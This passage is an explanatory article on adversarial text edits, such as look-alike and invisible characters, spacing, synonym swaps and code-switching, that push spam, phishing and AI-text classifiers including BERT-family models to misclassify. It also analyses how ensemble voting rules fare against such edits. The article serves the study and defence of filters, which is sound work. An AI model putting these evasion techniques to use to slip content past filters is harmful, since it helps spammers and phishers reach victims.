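# Why ensembles of different text classifiers can resist adversarial edits, and when they fail together

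## Text classifiers, adversarial edits and ensembles

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, social media companies use them to find hate speech and extremist posts, and schools use them to guess whether a student or an AI system wrote an essay. In each case, somebody has a motive to get a text past the classifier, and can often do so by slightly changing the wording. An adversarial edit is a small change that alters the classifier's output but not how a human reader understands the text.

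Adversarial edits can be very effective. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a hate-speech classifier whose accuracy fell from 91.8% to 13.1% on text edited with look-alike and invisible characters. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) states that recent attacks on the best transformers (the type of neural network behind most modern text classifiers) often succeed more than 90% of the time. One defence is to combine the verdicts of several classifiers that process text in different ways, in the hope that an edit which gets past one of them will not get past the rest.

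### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers output a score rather than a label. In spam filtering, the score is usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of spam, and whoever deploys the classifier chooses a threshold above which a message counts as spam. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a tutorial for programmers, gives the example of two emails with scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Many programs default to 0.5, but another threshold may work better. In an insurance example from *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a manual page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the best threshold for the insurer's purposes was around 0.02.

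A miss is a harmful text that passes as harmless, and a false alarm is a harmless text that the classifier flags. Raising the threshold for flagging generally reduces false alarms but increases misses. The miss rate is a share of all harmful texts, while the false-alarm rate is a share of all harmless texts, and this difference matters a great deal when spam is rare. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a detector that catches 98.66% of spam and flags 0.82% of legitimate messages. If half of all messages are spam, fewer than one flag in a hundred is wrong. If only 5% are spam, 10,000 messages yield about 493 correct flags and 78 false alarms, so roughly one flag in seven is wrong. A false alarm can also do more harm than a miss, since a blocked one-time password may lock someone out of a bank account.

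An attacker's edit only has to lower a message's score below the classifier's threshold, even if the message still looks suspicious. With a threshold of 0.5, a message scored 0.51 needs a much smaller reduction than one scored 0.99.

### One message, two inputs

Take the message "You won a free prize. Reply today to claim it." Neither of the models below receives it in that form.

A feature-based model receives a fixed list of computed numbers. Each number is a feature, and the person who builds the model decides in advance what the features are. For this message part of the list might be:

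| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Occurrences of "free" | 1 |
| Occurrences of "prize" | 1 |
| Occurrences of "meeting" | 0 |
| Number of words | 10 |
| Average words per sentence | 5 |
| Number of digits | 0 |

Real lists can have thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero for any one message. Salman and colleagues use plain word counts. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026), a study of phishing by text message, uses a weighted count called TF-IDF. TF-IDF multiplies a word's frequency in the message by a factor that shrinks as more messages contain the word, so "prize" weighs more than "to". Any information the list leaves out is lost, including sentence order, so swapping the two sentences of the example leaves every number in the table the same.

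A transformer receives text as a sequence of pieces. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, a step called tokenization. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the best-known transformer for classification, uses a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. Common words are single pieces, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into fragments. The example should come out as twelve pieces (ten words and two full stops). The model then turns each piece into a row of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT) that depends on the piece and its position, so swapping the sentences does change the input.

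### How the two models are trained

A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests on features ("does 'free' occur at least once?") that ends in a leaf with a score. A single small tree is a poor classifier, so gradient-boosted trees add up the leaf scores of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes a popular implementation (LightGBM is another). For every training message, the program computes g, the direction and size of the current error, and h, the rate at which g changes as the score changes. With the usual loss for yes/no tasks, g is the predicted probability p minus the true label (1 for spam, 0 otherwise), and h is p(1 − p). The best score for a leaf is then −G/(H + λ), where G and H are the sums of g and h over the messages in that leaf and λ is a penalty that keeps scores small. For example, if every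 message starts at p = 0.5 and ten messages land in one leaf, eight of them spam, then G = −3 and H = 2.5. With λ = 1, the leaf gets a score of about 0.86, which raises the predicted probability for those ten messages from 0.50 to about 0.70, and the next tree starts from these updated predictions. To choose each test, the program tries cut points on each feature and keeps the one that reduces the total error most.

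A fine-tuned transformer goes through two stages of training. The first, pretraining, needs no labels. Devlin and colleagues took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those behind a blank marker, and trained the network to recover the originals from the surrounding text. Each layer of the network recomputes the numbers that represent each word piece, using those of all the other pieces to its left and right. By the last layer, "free" in "free prize" has different numbers from "free" in "are you free on Friday?". The second stage, fine-tuning, adds one small output layer and continues training on labelled examples of a single task, such as spam and legitimate messages, adjusting all of the network's parameters (110 million in the smaller version). Devlin and colleagues report that this stage takes an hour or less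 on one of Google's specialised machines.

So the trees have only the labelled examples to go on, while the transformer also carries over what it picked up from billions of words of ordinary prose. The difference shows before anyone edits anything. On 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, the BERT model of Salman and colleagues missed 1.06% of the spam and their LightGBM model missed 14.73%, with false alarm rates of 0.30% and 0.42%. (A weak partner can still be useful, provided that it catches some of what the strong one misses.)

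### Families of adversarial edits

Chai and colleagues count an edit as adversarial only if the classifier gets the original right and the edited version wrong, and the two versions mean the same. Spam that gets through unedited is an ordinary miss. Chai and colleagues group edits by whether they change characters, words or sentences. Dividing the character edits further helps when comparing trees with transformers, because a misspelling, a stray space and an invisible character affect the two models' inputs in different ways.

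| Family | "You won a free prize" after the edit |
|---|---|
| Visible character change | You won a fere prize |
| Spacing | You won a fr ee prize |
| Encoding-level change | You won a free prize (identical on screen, but one letter has a different character code) |
| Word substitution | You won a free award |
| Paraphrase | There is a gift here with your name on it, at no charge |

Visible character changes include dropped, added and swapped letters, accents, and digits or symbols that resemble letters. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) gives "demorcats" and "dem0cr@ts" as examples, and criticizes researchers for mostly inventing such edits from known model weaknesses instead of collecting them from what people write online. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), which studies detectors of AI-written text, also covers typos and look-alike letters, along with invisible formatting characters, with at most one edit per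 word.

Encoding-level changes exploit the fact that a computer stores each character as a numeric code. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look alike but have different codes, and some characters have no width, so readers don't notice them. But a tokenizer turns a word containing such a character into an "unknown" marker or the wrong fragments, as *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues developed these edits into a general attack on language software in *Bad Characters* (2021). Criminals had already used zero-width characters inside web addresses to get past Microsoft's filters, in a 2018 phishing method described in *Fall of Giants* (2021). To test whether such edits survive a phone network, Salman and colleagues sent ten messages of each type to an Android phone and an iPhone. The invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact on both, but a related trick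 that reverses the display order of the text did not. They used one SIM card in one country, so other networks may behave differently.

Character edits seem to preserve meaning fairly reliably. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that look-alike swaps affected people only mildly or not at all. Word substitution is less reliable. Salman and colleagues replace words with their nearest neighbours in a space where words from similar contexts sit close together, and opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" can be close neighbours there. Chiuseni and colleagues, whose edits include translating key phrases between English and Swahili, checked readability by hand on a sample. Some edits counted as successful in this literature may therefore have changed the text's meaning, in which case the classifier that let them pass was not wrong.

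### What the attacker knows

A blind attacker edits text without any feedback from the classifier. The look-alike character swaps in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* suit this attacker because they require no knowledge of the model, or of language beyond the alphabet.

Other attackers have access to one model. Some can only query it, like the attacker Salman and colleagues assume, who submits messages, sees the verdicts and can keep trying. Others can inspect the model's internals. Chiuseni and colleagues ranked the pieces of each message by the weight the transformer's last layer gave them, then edited only the top three, six or ten. They did this because blind edits had lowered the transformers' F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) by less than 3% in preliminary runs. Their tree models faced only blind edits, so any comparison between the trees and the transformers in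 that study also compares two kinds of attacker.

An adaptive attacker designs edits against the whole ensemble and keeps editing until the combined verdict changes. An attacker with access to only one member may still succeed through transfer, in which an edit made against one model also works on another.

### The case for a mixed ensemble

An ensemble is a set of classifiers and a rule that combines their outputs into one verdict. Gradient-boosted trees are already an ensemble, but all the trees use the same table of numbers, so any damage to that table affects them all. In a heterogeneous ensemble, the members differ in their inputs or their architecture. Salman and colleagues compare three simple rules for combining them. The any-flag rule flags a text if at least one member flags it, the majority rule if more than half do, and the consensus rule only if all do.

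The usual case for ensembles, which Chai and colleagues repeat, is that an attacker must now deceive most of the members instead of one. That much is true under a majority rule. It is also no comfort if the edit that deceives one of them deceives the others for free. A fuller version of the argument needs three premises:

1. The members draw on different evidence.
2. An edit that destroys one kind of evidence spares the other.
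3. The combination rule can use what the edit spared.

Two classifiers that represent text differently can still rely on the same words. A model that uses a table of word counts and one that uses a sequence of word pieces may both rely mostly on "free" and "prize", and then replacing those two words hurts both. Still, edits may transfer less easily between a tree model on word counts and BERT, because the two differ in both tokenization and architecture. Salman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yuan and colleagues in which tokenization had the largest influence on whether edits transfer, followed by architecture. But Yuan and colleagues studied neural classifiers, so applying their result to tree models is an extrapolation.

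Whether an adversarial edit fools every member of an ensemble depends as much on the edit as on the members. Chai and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Jin and colleagues crafted word substitutions against one neural network and fooled it 100% of the time. The same texts fooled a second type of network 84.9% of the time and BERT 90.2% of the time. Although the three models had different architectures, combining them in an ensemble would have given very little extra protection against that attack.

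An ensemble can let an edited message through even when one member flags it. Suppose the trees miss "You won a fr ee prize" and the transformer flags it. The consensus and majority rules both let the message through, because with only two members, each rule requires both to flag it. Only the any-flag rule stops it, but that rule also passes on every false alarm from either member.

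## Why the same edit affects trees and transformers differently

In the example "You won a fr ee prize", the trees were assumed to miss the message and the transformer to flag it. That is a fair guess for trees that use word counts but a poor one for trees that use sentence lengths and punctuation, because a stray space inside one word hardly changes those numbers.

### A misspelled word in a table of counts

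Some edits visibly change a word's characters, as in "You won a fere prize. Reply today to claim it." A word-count model has one column for each word in its vocabulary, which is fixed after training. The vocabulary includes "free" but almost certainly not "fere", so the count of "free" falls from 1 to 0 and no other count rises, just as if the sender had deleted the word.

Every tree that tests for "free" now sends the message down its other branch. Three invented trees show what this does to the score:

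| Test | Leaf score if yes | Leaf score if no |
|---|---|---|
| "free" occurs | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| "prize" occurs | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| "claim" occurs | +0.3 | −0.1 |

The original message's scores add up to 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.9. The logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns a total s into a probability, here 0.87. Misspelling "free" lowers the total to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65, which is still spam at a threshold of 0.5. Misspelling "prize" as well lowers the total to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, so the message gets through. Each misspelling removes the word's positive score and adds the negative score in the last column. The score for the absence of "free" is negative because most legitimate messages in the training data lack the word.

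Many word-count models, including the tree models that Chiuseni and colleagues test, also count short runs of words. In these models, a single misspelling or stray space sets several counts to zero at once, such as those for "free", "a free" and "free prize".

### The same misspelling in a transformer

A transformer's input keeps a trace of the misspelled word, though not always a useful one. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) gives the example "beautiful about human natuee". BERT's tokenizer splits the text at spaces, takes the longest vocabulary piece that matches the start of each word, and repeats this on the remainder. "Natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e", none of which relates to nature. But "beautiful" and "human" remain, and each layer of the network recomputes the numbers for the three fragments from those of the surrounding words, so the final score may barely change.

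Context only partly compensates for typos. Kumar and colleagues replaced random characters in film reviews with neighbouring keys on the keyboard and fine-tuned BERT on equally noisy text. Its F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.79 with 5% of characters replaced and to 0.53 with 12.5%. At five letters a word, replacing 5% of characters puts a typo in more than one word in five. The effect also depends heavily on which word contains the typo. *Adv-BERT* (2020) ranks the words in film-review sentences by their influence on BERT's output. A single typo in the most influential word lowered the model's score from 92.9 to 69.0, while one in the least influential word lowered it only to 91.7.

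The fragments of a misspelled word can hurt a transformer more than the word's absence would. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes tests by Yang and Gao in which misspellings hurt BERT significantly more than adding or removing whole words did. Misspelling a word has the same effect on a word-count model as removing it, but with a transformer it also adds misleading fragments to the input.

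It is doubtful that word pieces are what protects a transformer from misspellings. Kumar and colleagues compared ordinary BERT with a version whose tokenizer keeps words whole, so that every misspelled word became an "unknown" marker. On a sentence-comparison task, adding 5% noise lowered the whole-word version's score from 0.69 to 0.59 and the ordinary version's from 0.89 to 0.75, relative losses of 14% and 16%. Working on single characters doesn't guarantee protection either. In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) trained three character-level networks to detect phishing emails, and all three were vulnerable to an attack that altered up to 10% of the characters.

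Look-alike letters from another alphabet tend to do more damage than typos. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trains ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on edited examples and tests how well it detects AI-written text. The detector ranked a random AI-written text above a random human one about 99.8% of the time with simple character edits and 96.7% with look-alikes. This is probably because a typo breaks into fragments of ordinary Latin letters, which are common in pretraining text, while a Cyrillic letter almost never appears there in the middle of an English word.

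### Synonyms and style features

Replacing "free prize" with "complimentary award" reduces both word counts to zero, as the misspellings did. A model built on style features gets a very different list of inputs. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, gives formulas for several such features, three of which are easy to calculate for the example. The last column uses the paraphrase "There is a gift here with your name on it, at no charge" as the first sentence.

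| Feature | Original | Synonyms | "fr ee" | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words ÷ all words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Words ÷ sentences | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

One-for-one synonym swaps don't change any of the three, and they don't change punctuation or the rates of function words such as "a", "to" and "it". They do raise average word length, from 3.5 letters to 4.4.

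Some style features are less stable. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) trains a tree model on five features. One is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words are under a simple language model, which an unusual synonym should raise. Another is the depth of each sentence's grammatical structure, which depends on a separate program parsing the sentence correctly. A full rewrite can change almost any style feature. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had language models rewrite personal stories and found large shifts in 13 style markers, all in consistent directions. Even the best method for matching rewrites to their originals by style failed on more than 85% of the texts.

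Well-chosen synonyms can sharply reduce a transformer's accuracy. TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tries out replacements for influential words and keeps those that push the classifier towards a wrong answer. *ProTransformer* (2024) reports that on a news-topic task, the attack reduced the accuracy of two smaller relatives of BERT, DistilBERT from 93.5% to 13.2% and ALBERT from 93.0% to 20.6%. Some word-substitution attacks do much less harm. In the SMS experiments of Salman and colleagues, which allowed changes only to 500 common spam keywords, word swaps lowered BERT's score by less than two points. The mixing of context that helps a transformer handle a typo also lets a replaced word change the numbers for every other word in the sentence, and an attacker with enough tries can find a replacement that changes them in the attacker's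 favour.

Some of this damage may come from invalid word replacements rather than a weakness in the model. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that a common automatic check for similar meaning has trouble catching some kinds of invalid replacement. Still, many of the replacements would have to be invalid to account for a fall of 80 points.

So an edit could plausibly fool a transformer but not the trees. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022), in *Machine Generated Text*, likewise suggest that computed features may resist attacks designed for neural networks. But a feature that stays the same after an edit is useful only if it also separates the two classes. For example, "You won a free prize" and "You left a blue jacket" both have five words. A spam filter that used only sentence length could not tell them apart, even though swapping in one-word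 synonyms would never change its output.

### Features matter more than the learner

When trees that use word counts are weak against misspellings, the weakness comes from the word counts, so it would be wrong to conclude that trees themselves are weak against misspellings and transformers against synonyms. A feature-based model computes f(φ(x)), where φ turns the text x into a list of numbers and f is the function produced by the learner (the training procedure, such as gradient boosting). If an edited text x′ yields the same list, so that φ(x′) = φ(x), then f(φ(x′)) = f(φ(x)) for any f. An edit that leaves the features unchanged therefore cannot change the model's output, and no learner can recover information that φ discards.

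The same holds for a transformer, where φ is the tokenizer. The lower-case version of BERT gives identical outputs for "FREE" and "free" because its tokenizer converts text to lower case first.

One way to check this is to keep the features and change the learner. Salman and colleagues gave the same word counts to a support vector machine (which uses no trees), a random forest and LightGBM, and each caught less than 20% of spam under every type of edit.

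Researchers also train the same learner on different features. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) trains XGBoost on 623 style features, including punctuation and function words. By the argument above, that model should withstand many edits that defeat XGBoost trained on word counts. *StyleDecipher* (2025) trains XGBoost on features that come partly from a neural encoder of writing style. Those trees presumably inherit any weaknesses the encoder has, so knowing that the classifier is a tree model does little to predict which edits will work against it.

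*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) supports a similar view with experiments on detectors of AI-written text, where statistical and structural features failed under different edits. One detector used the events that a text describes, but it was still sensitive to paraphrase, and errors in extracting the events gave it another way to fail. A detector based on RoBERTa, another variant of BERT, produced scores that closely followed vocabulary variety. Look-alike letters helped an attacker against it, but paraphrasing did not. A transformer can use meaning, but fine-tuning may lead it to rely on a much simpler cue, and then the edits that matter are the ones that disturb that cue.

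The learner does affect how strongly the score reacts once a feature has moved. A tree with a cut point at 8 words per sentence ignores a change from 5 to 5.5 and reacts fully to a change from 7.9 to 8.1. Logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, reacts a little to both. (These flat stretches can also make trees look more robust than they are in some attack tests.)

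### Five models on SMS phishing

Chiuseni and colleagues offer the most detailed comparison of word-count trees with transformers under graded attacks. They compare five models on 27,037 text messages in English and Swahili, of which 356 are malicious. Two are tree models that use TF-IDF counts, XGBoost and a random forest, which combines many independently trained trees. The third is a neural network that takes whole words in order as input, and the last two are the multilingual transformers mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa.

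Each model faced three attacks at low, medium and high intensity, with Google's Gemini model writing the edited messages. Character obfuscation covers look-alike letters, invisible characters and misspellings. Structural perturbation adds or removes spaces and shifts punctuation. Code-switching translates key phrases into the other language. The measure of damage is the share of its original F1 that a model loses:

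relative loss = (F1 on clean text − F1 on edited text) / F1 on clean text

XGBoost, for instance, went from 0.895 to 0.011 under the strongest character obfuscation, a relative loss of 0.988. The full results at high intensity are:

| Model | Clean F1 | Character obfuscation | Structural perturbation | Code-switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.894 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost | 0.895 | 0.988 | 0.914 | 0.249 |
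| Whole-word neural network | 0.897 | 0.487 | 0.722 | 0.268 |
| mBERT | 0.943 | 0.152 | 0.322 | 0.027 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.957 | 0.233 | 0.351 | 0.048 |

The first two attacks affect the tree models roughly as one would expect from the misspelling example. The whole-word network falls between the trees and the transformers. It has the same trouble with unknown words as the trees, but it can make some use of the surrounding words.

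Under code-switching, the random forest lost nearly three times as much as XGBoost on the same kind of features, so the gap must come from the learner or its settings. Chiuseni and colleagues suggest that the forest relies on a few trigger words in one language while XGBoost relies on more features, though they don't test this. If they are right, the features made the damage possible and the learner determined how large it was. The translations hardly affected the transformers. Chiuseni and colleagues attribute this to multilingual pretraining, which represents equivalent phrases in different languages with similar numbers. A BERT pretrained only on English would probably do much worse.

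The intensity of an attack matters as much as its type. At low intensity, every model lost less than 6% of its F1. But XGBoost's loss from character obfuscation rose from 0.033 at low intensity to 0.462 at medium and 0.988 at high. The three invented trees behave the same way. The message stays above the threshold after the first misspelling and falls below it after the second.

The test set contains only about 71 malicious messages, so a single message is worth roughly a point of F1. The two transformers differ by fewer than ten messages under character obfuscation, but the gap between 0.988 and 0.152 is far too large to be explained by the small sample. A harder problem is that only the transformers faced targeted edits. Generic edits had barely affected them in preliminary runs, so using the same generic attack on every model would probably have widened the gap. It remains unclear how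 the trees would fare against a targeted attack. XGBoost's score could hardly have fallen further under character obfuscation, but well-chosen translations might lower it by much more than 0.249.

On email, by contrast, a linear model and a transformer lost about the same accuracy. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, trained logistic regression on TF-IDF counts alongside DistilBERT and tested both on the same 275 edited emails. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 64.0% for logistic regression and from 99.0% to 63.6% for DistilBERT. Logistic regression relied mostly on words like "click" and "account", while DistilBERT relied on names and scattered context words. Their top-ranked features did not overlap at all, so using different evidence evidently doesn't guarantee different robustness.

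This result is limited evidence, though. Most of the errors were false alarms: 78 and 85 of the 112 legitimate emails were flagged, while 21 and 15 of the 163 phishing emails were missed. A phisher has no reason to edit other people's legitimate mail. The edited emails also came from a different collection than the training data, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi give no scores for the same emails before editing, so the change of source may explain part of the drop.

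### What survives each edit

The table below shows which evidence each type of model can still use after an edit. Entries marked M are based on experiments that measured the damage to a model of that type, and entries marked I are inferred from how the features work.

| Edit | Word-count trees | Style-feature trees | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible character change | Counts of untouched words (M) | Sentence lengths, punctuation, most function words (I) | Context and fragments of the word (M) |
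| Spacing | Counts of untouched words (M) | Punctuation and number of sentences; word totals shift slightly (I) | Context and fragments of the word (M) |
| Encoding-level change | Counts of untouched words (M) | Sentence lengths and punctuation, if the program still splits words correctly (I) | Context, often not enough against look-alike letters (M) |
| Word substitution | Counts of untouched words (M) | Nearly everything (I) | Context and approximate meaning, unless the attacker searches for the worst synonyms (M) |
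| Paraphrase | Counts of any words the new version reuses (I) | Little that one can count on (I) | Overall meaning, if the model uses it (M) |

The middle column of this table has the weakest evidence. *Voice Under Revision* measured how rewriting changes style features, but not how those changes affect a tree model's predictions. Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring this directly in *StylOch at PAN*. They trained LightGBM on the frequencies of grammatical tags, punctuation and dictionary forms of words, and its F1 score was 0.911 on ordinary test texts and 0.746 on deliberately disguised ones. This result doesn't fit in any single cell because the texts were disguised in many ways and some of the features were words.

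Trees trained on style features have their clearest advantage over a transformer when the edit substitutes words. Trees trained on word counts have no such advantage for any edit in the table, because the transformer generally retains whatever information they do, along with the context.

Two models with different weaknesses don't necessarily complement each other. In the SMS phishing results, character obfuscation was the worst attack for XGBoost and structural perturbation was the worst for mBERT. But mBERT's score fell far less than XGBoost's under all three high-intensity attacks, and it was also higher on clean text. If every malicious message that gets past mBERT also gets past XGBoost, adding XGBoost to the ensemble contributes only false alarms. Separate F1 scores don't show whether XGBoost catches messages that mBERT misses, because two models with identical scores might miss exactly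 the same messages or entirely different ones.

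## How voting rules turn individual misses into joint ones

Suppose mBERT and XGBoost each miss 20% of malicious messages. A filter that uses both could miss from 0% to 40% of them, depending on how many messages both models miss and which rule combines their predictions.

### Five ways to combine verdicts

The any-flag, majority and consensus rules count yes/no verdicts. Score averaging compares the mean of the members' scores with a threshold. Stacking trains another model to make the final decision from the members' scores.

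| Rule | The ensemble misses a harmful text when | The ensemble flags a harmless text when |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | every member misses it | at least one member flags it |
| Majority | at least half of the members miss it | more than half of the members flag it |
| Consensus | at least one member misses it | every member flags it |
| Score averaging | the mean score is below the threshold | the mean score reaches the threshold |
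| Stacking | the further model classifies the set of scores as harmless | the further model classifies the set of scores as harmful |

The names of these rules differ between fields. Salman and colleagues call the any-flag rule "minority", defined as at least one vote for spam. Doctors face the same choice of rules when they combine diagnostic tests. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) give the name "believe the positive" for the any-flag rule and "believe the negative" for the consensus rule. A majority vote can tie when the number of members is even. Salman and colleagues let a tied message through, while *On Ensemble Learning* (2021) suggests flipping a coin.

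Score averaging doesn't correspond to any fixed number of votes. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 average 0.57, so the ensemble flags the text although only one member would. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 average 0.43, so the text gets through although two members would flag it. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) lists as an advantage that averaging includes a classifier's support for the right answer even when that answer isn't its top choice. But an edit that pushes one member's score close to zero can cancel flags from two members that scored just above the threshold. *On Ensemble Learning* also lists a rule that takes the maximum score, which is the same as the any-flag rule if all members use the same threshold.

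In stacking, the model that combines the scores might be a logistic regression that computes 3 × (transformer score) + 1 × (tree score) − 2 and flags the text if the result is above zero. Scores of 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.1, so the text is flagged. If an edit lowers only the tree score, to 0.1, the result is −0.1 and the text is not flagged. Training sets the weights, so a stacking model trained only on unedited texts may rely heavily on a member whose score is easy to lower with edits.

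### Two members

Let pA and pB be the miss rates of two members, and φ the correlation of their misses. φ is 1 if the members miss exactly the same texts, 0 if their misses are independent, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Then

P(both miss) = pA·pB + φ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

The product pA·pB is the joint miss rate if the two members miss independently, and the other term adjusts it for correlation between their misses. If each member misses 20% of harmful texts, the product is 4% and the square root is 0.16, so each 0.1 increase in φ adds 1.6 percentage points to the joint miss rate.

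| φ | Both members miss (any-flag rule misses) | At least one misses (consensus rule misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The last column is pA + pB − P(both miss). At φ = 1 the choice of rule makes no difference, because the two members miss exactly the same texts. At φ = −0.25 they would never miss the same text, so the any-flag rule would catch everything.

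The joint miss rate can't exceed min(pA, pB), since any text that both members miss counts as a miss for each. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the same limit in its formula for two medical tests. When the miss rates differ, this limit also keeps φ below 1. Salman and colleagues' BERT model missed 1.06% of unedited spam, and their LightGBM model missed 14.73%. Even if LightGBM missed every message that BERT missed, φ would be only about 0.25. So a low φ between a strong model and a weak one doesn't show that the weak one catches anything the strong one misses.

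The same formula works for false alarms, with the false-alarm rates in place of pA and pB. Suppose both members wrongly flag 2% of harmless texts:

| φ of false alarms | Any-flag rule's false-alarm rate | Consensus rule's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 2.98% | 1.02% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |

Under the any-flag rule, the ideal pair of models would miss different spam but wrongly flag the same legitimate messages. The reverse is true under the consensus rule. Overlap in misses is measured on spam and overlap in false alarms on legitimate messages, and one can be high while the other is low. A single figure for how often two models agree therefore doesn't show which kind of error they share.

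Fanshawe and colleagues give a medical example with real counts. A stool test for bowel cancer caught nine of the ten cancers and gave a false alarm for 9.9% of patients without cancer. If a repeat test were independent of the first, the any-flag rule would catch 99% of cancers, with a false-alarm rate of 18.9%. But the repeat test missed the same patient, so the combination still caught 90%, with a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. The correlation between the two tests' results was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among the rest. Ten cancers are too few for a good estimate, but the example shows how assuming independence can lead us to expect an improvement that doesn't occur.

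Overlap also appeared among tests from different makers. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) compared nine Covid antibody tests in 36 pairs. On average, both tests in a pair detected the same infected sample 1.42 times as often as independence predicts. If two tests each detected 60% of infected samples, that factor would mean both miss 31% of them, rather than the 16% expected under independence.

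### Three or more members

With three independent members that each miss 20%, the any-flag rule misses 0.2³ = 0.8% of harmful texts and the consensus rule misses 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. A majority vote fails if at least two members miss, which happens with probability

pA·pB + pA·pC + pB·pC − 2·pA·pB·pC = 10.4%

This is about half the miss rate of each member. But a majority can also do worse than its members. Suppose each of the three misses 20 out of 100 texts, and whenever one member misses a text, exactly one other does too. The 60 misses then fall in pairs on 30 texts, and the majority misses all 30. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives twice the members' average error rate as the general upper limit on a majority vote's error rate. Each text the majority gets wrong requires errors from at least half of the members, so the members' total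 number of errors limits how many texts the majority can get wrong.

On Ensemble Learning compares three strongly correlated classifiers, with accuracies of 80%, 80% and 70%, and three less correlated ones, with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%. The less correlated group gives the better majority vote, even though its classifiers are less accurate on average. On ten texts, those classifiers make nine errors in total, and if no two errors fell on the same text, the majority would be right every time.

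Adding members helps much less when they are correlated. If every member misses a share p of harmful texts and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of the share of n members that miss a given text is

p(1 − p)·(φ + (1 − φ)/n)

This shrinks towards zero as n grows if φ = 0, but if φ = 0.25 it never falls below a quarter of p(1 − p), the value for four independent members. A hundred such classifiers therefore vary, as a group, about as much as four independent ones. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) points out that classifiers usually learn from the same training data and estimate the same thing, so some correlation is normal.

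Majority voting also depends on the members being right more than half of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), adding independent voters makes a majority more reliable if each is right more often than not, and less reliable if each is wrong more often than not. Adversarial edits can lower a classifier's accuracy from above half to below it. A member that catches 85% of ordinary spam but only 7% of edited spam is a useful voter only when the spam is unedited.

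How often each pair of classifiers misses the same text doesn't determine how often all three do. Suppose that, out of four texts, A misses texts 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4. Each pair shares one missed text out of four, as independence predicts, and all three miss text 1. If C misses texts 2 and 3 instead, each pair still shares one missed text, but all three never miss the same one. Finding the joint failure rate of a three-member ensemble therefore requires counting the texts that all three miss.

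### Seven spam filters

Salman and colleagues published enough results to make that count possible. They trained seven filters on 57,018 text messages from a collection that spans 2012 to 2024:

- a support vector machine, a random forest and LightGBM, all using word counts;
- fastText, a simple classifier that averages learned numbers for words and short runs of words;
- an LSTM and a CNN, two small neural networks that take up to 50 words in order, with a single "unknown" marker for any word outside a vocabulary of 14,000;
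- a small BERT with 28.8 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the version with 110 million.

None of the models' settings were tuned. On unedited spam, fastText came closest to BERT, missing 2.66%, followed by the LSTM, which missed 5.56%. BERT also caught 910 of 913 phishing messages from a separate collection published in 2024, so its good score isn't just due to similarity between its training and test messages.

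Salman and colleagues then applied nine kinds of edit to a set of spam messages. The six visible kinds changed at most one character in each affected keyword, or replaced the keyword, and left links and phone numbers unchanged. The other three used invisible characters, look-alike characters and reversed display order, though the reversed order doesn't survive delivery to a phone. The attacker edits individual messages and doesn't adapt to the ensemble's verdict.

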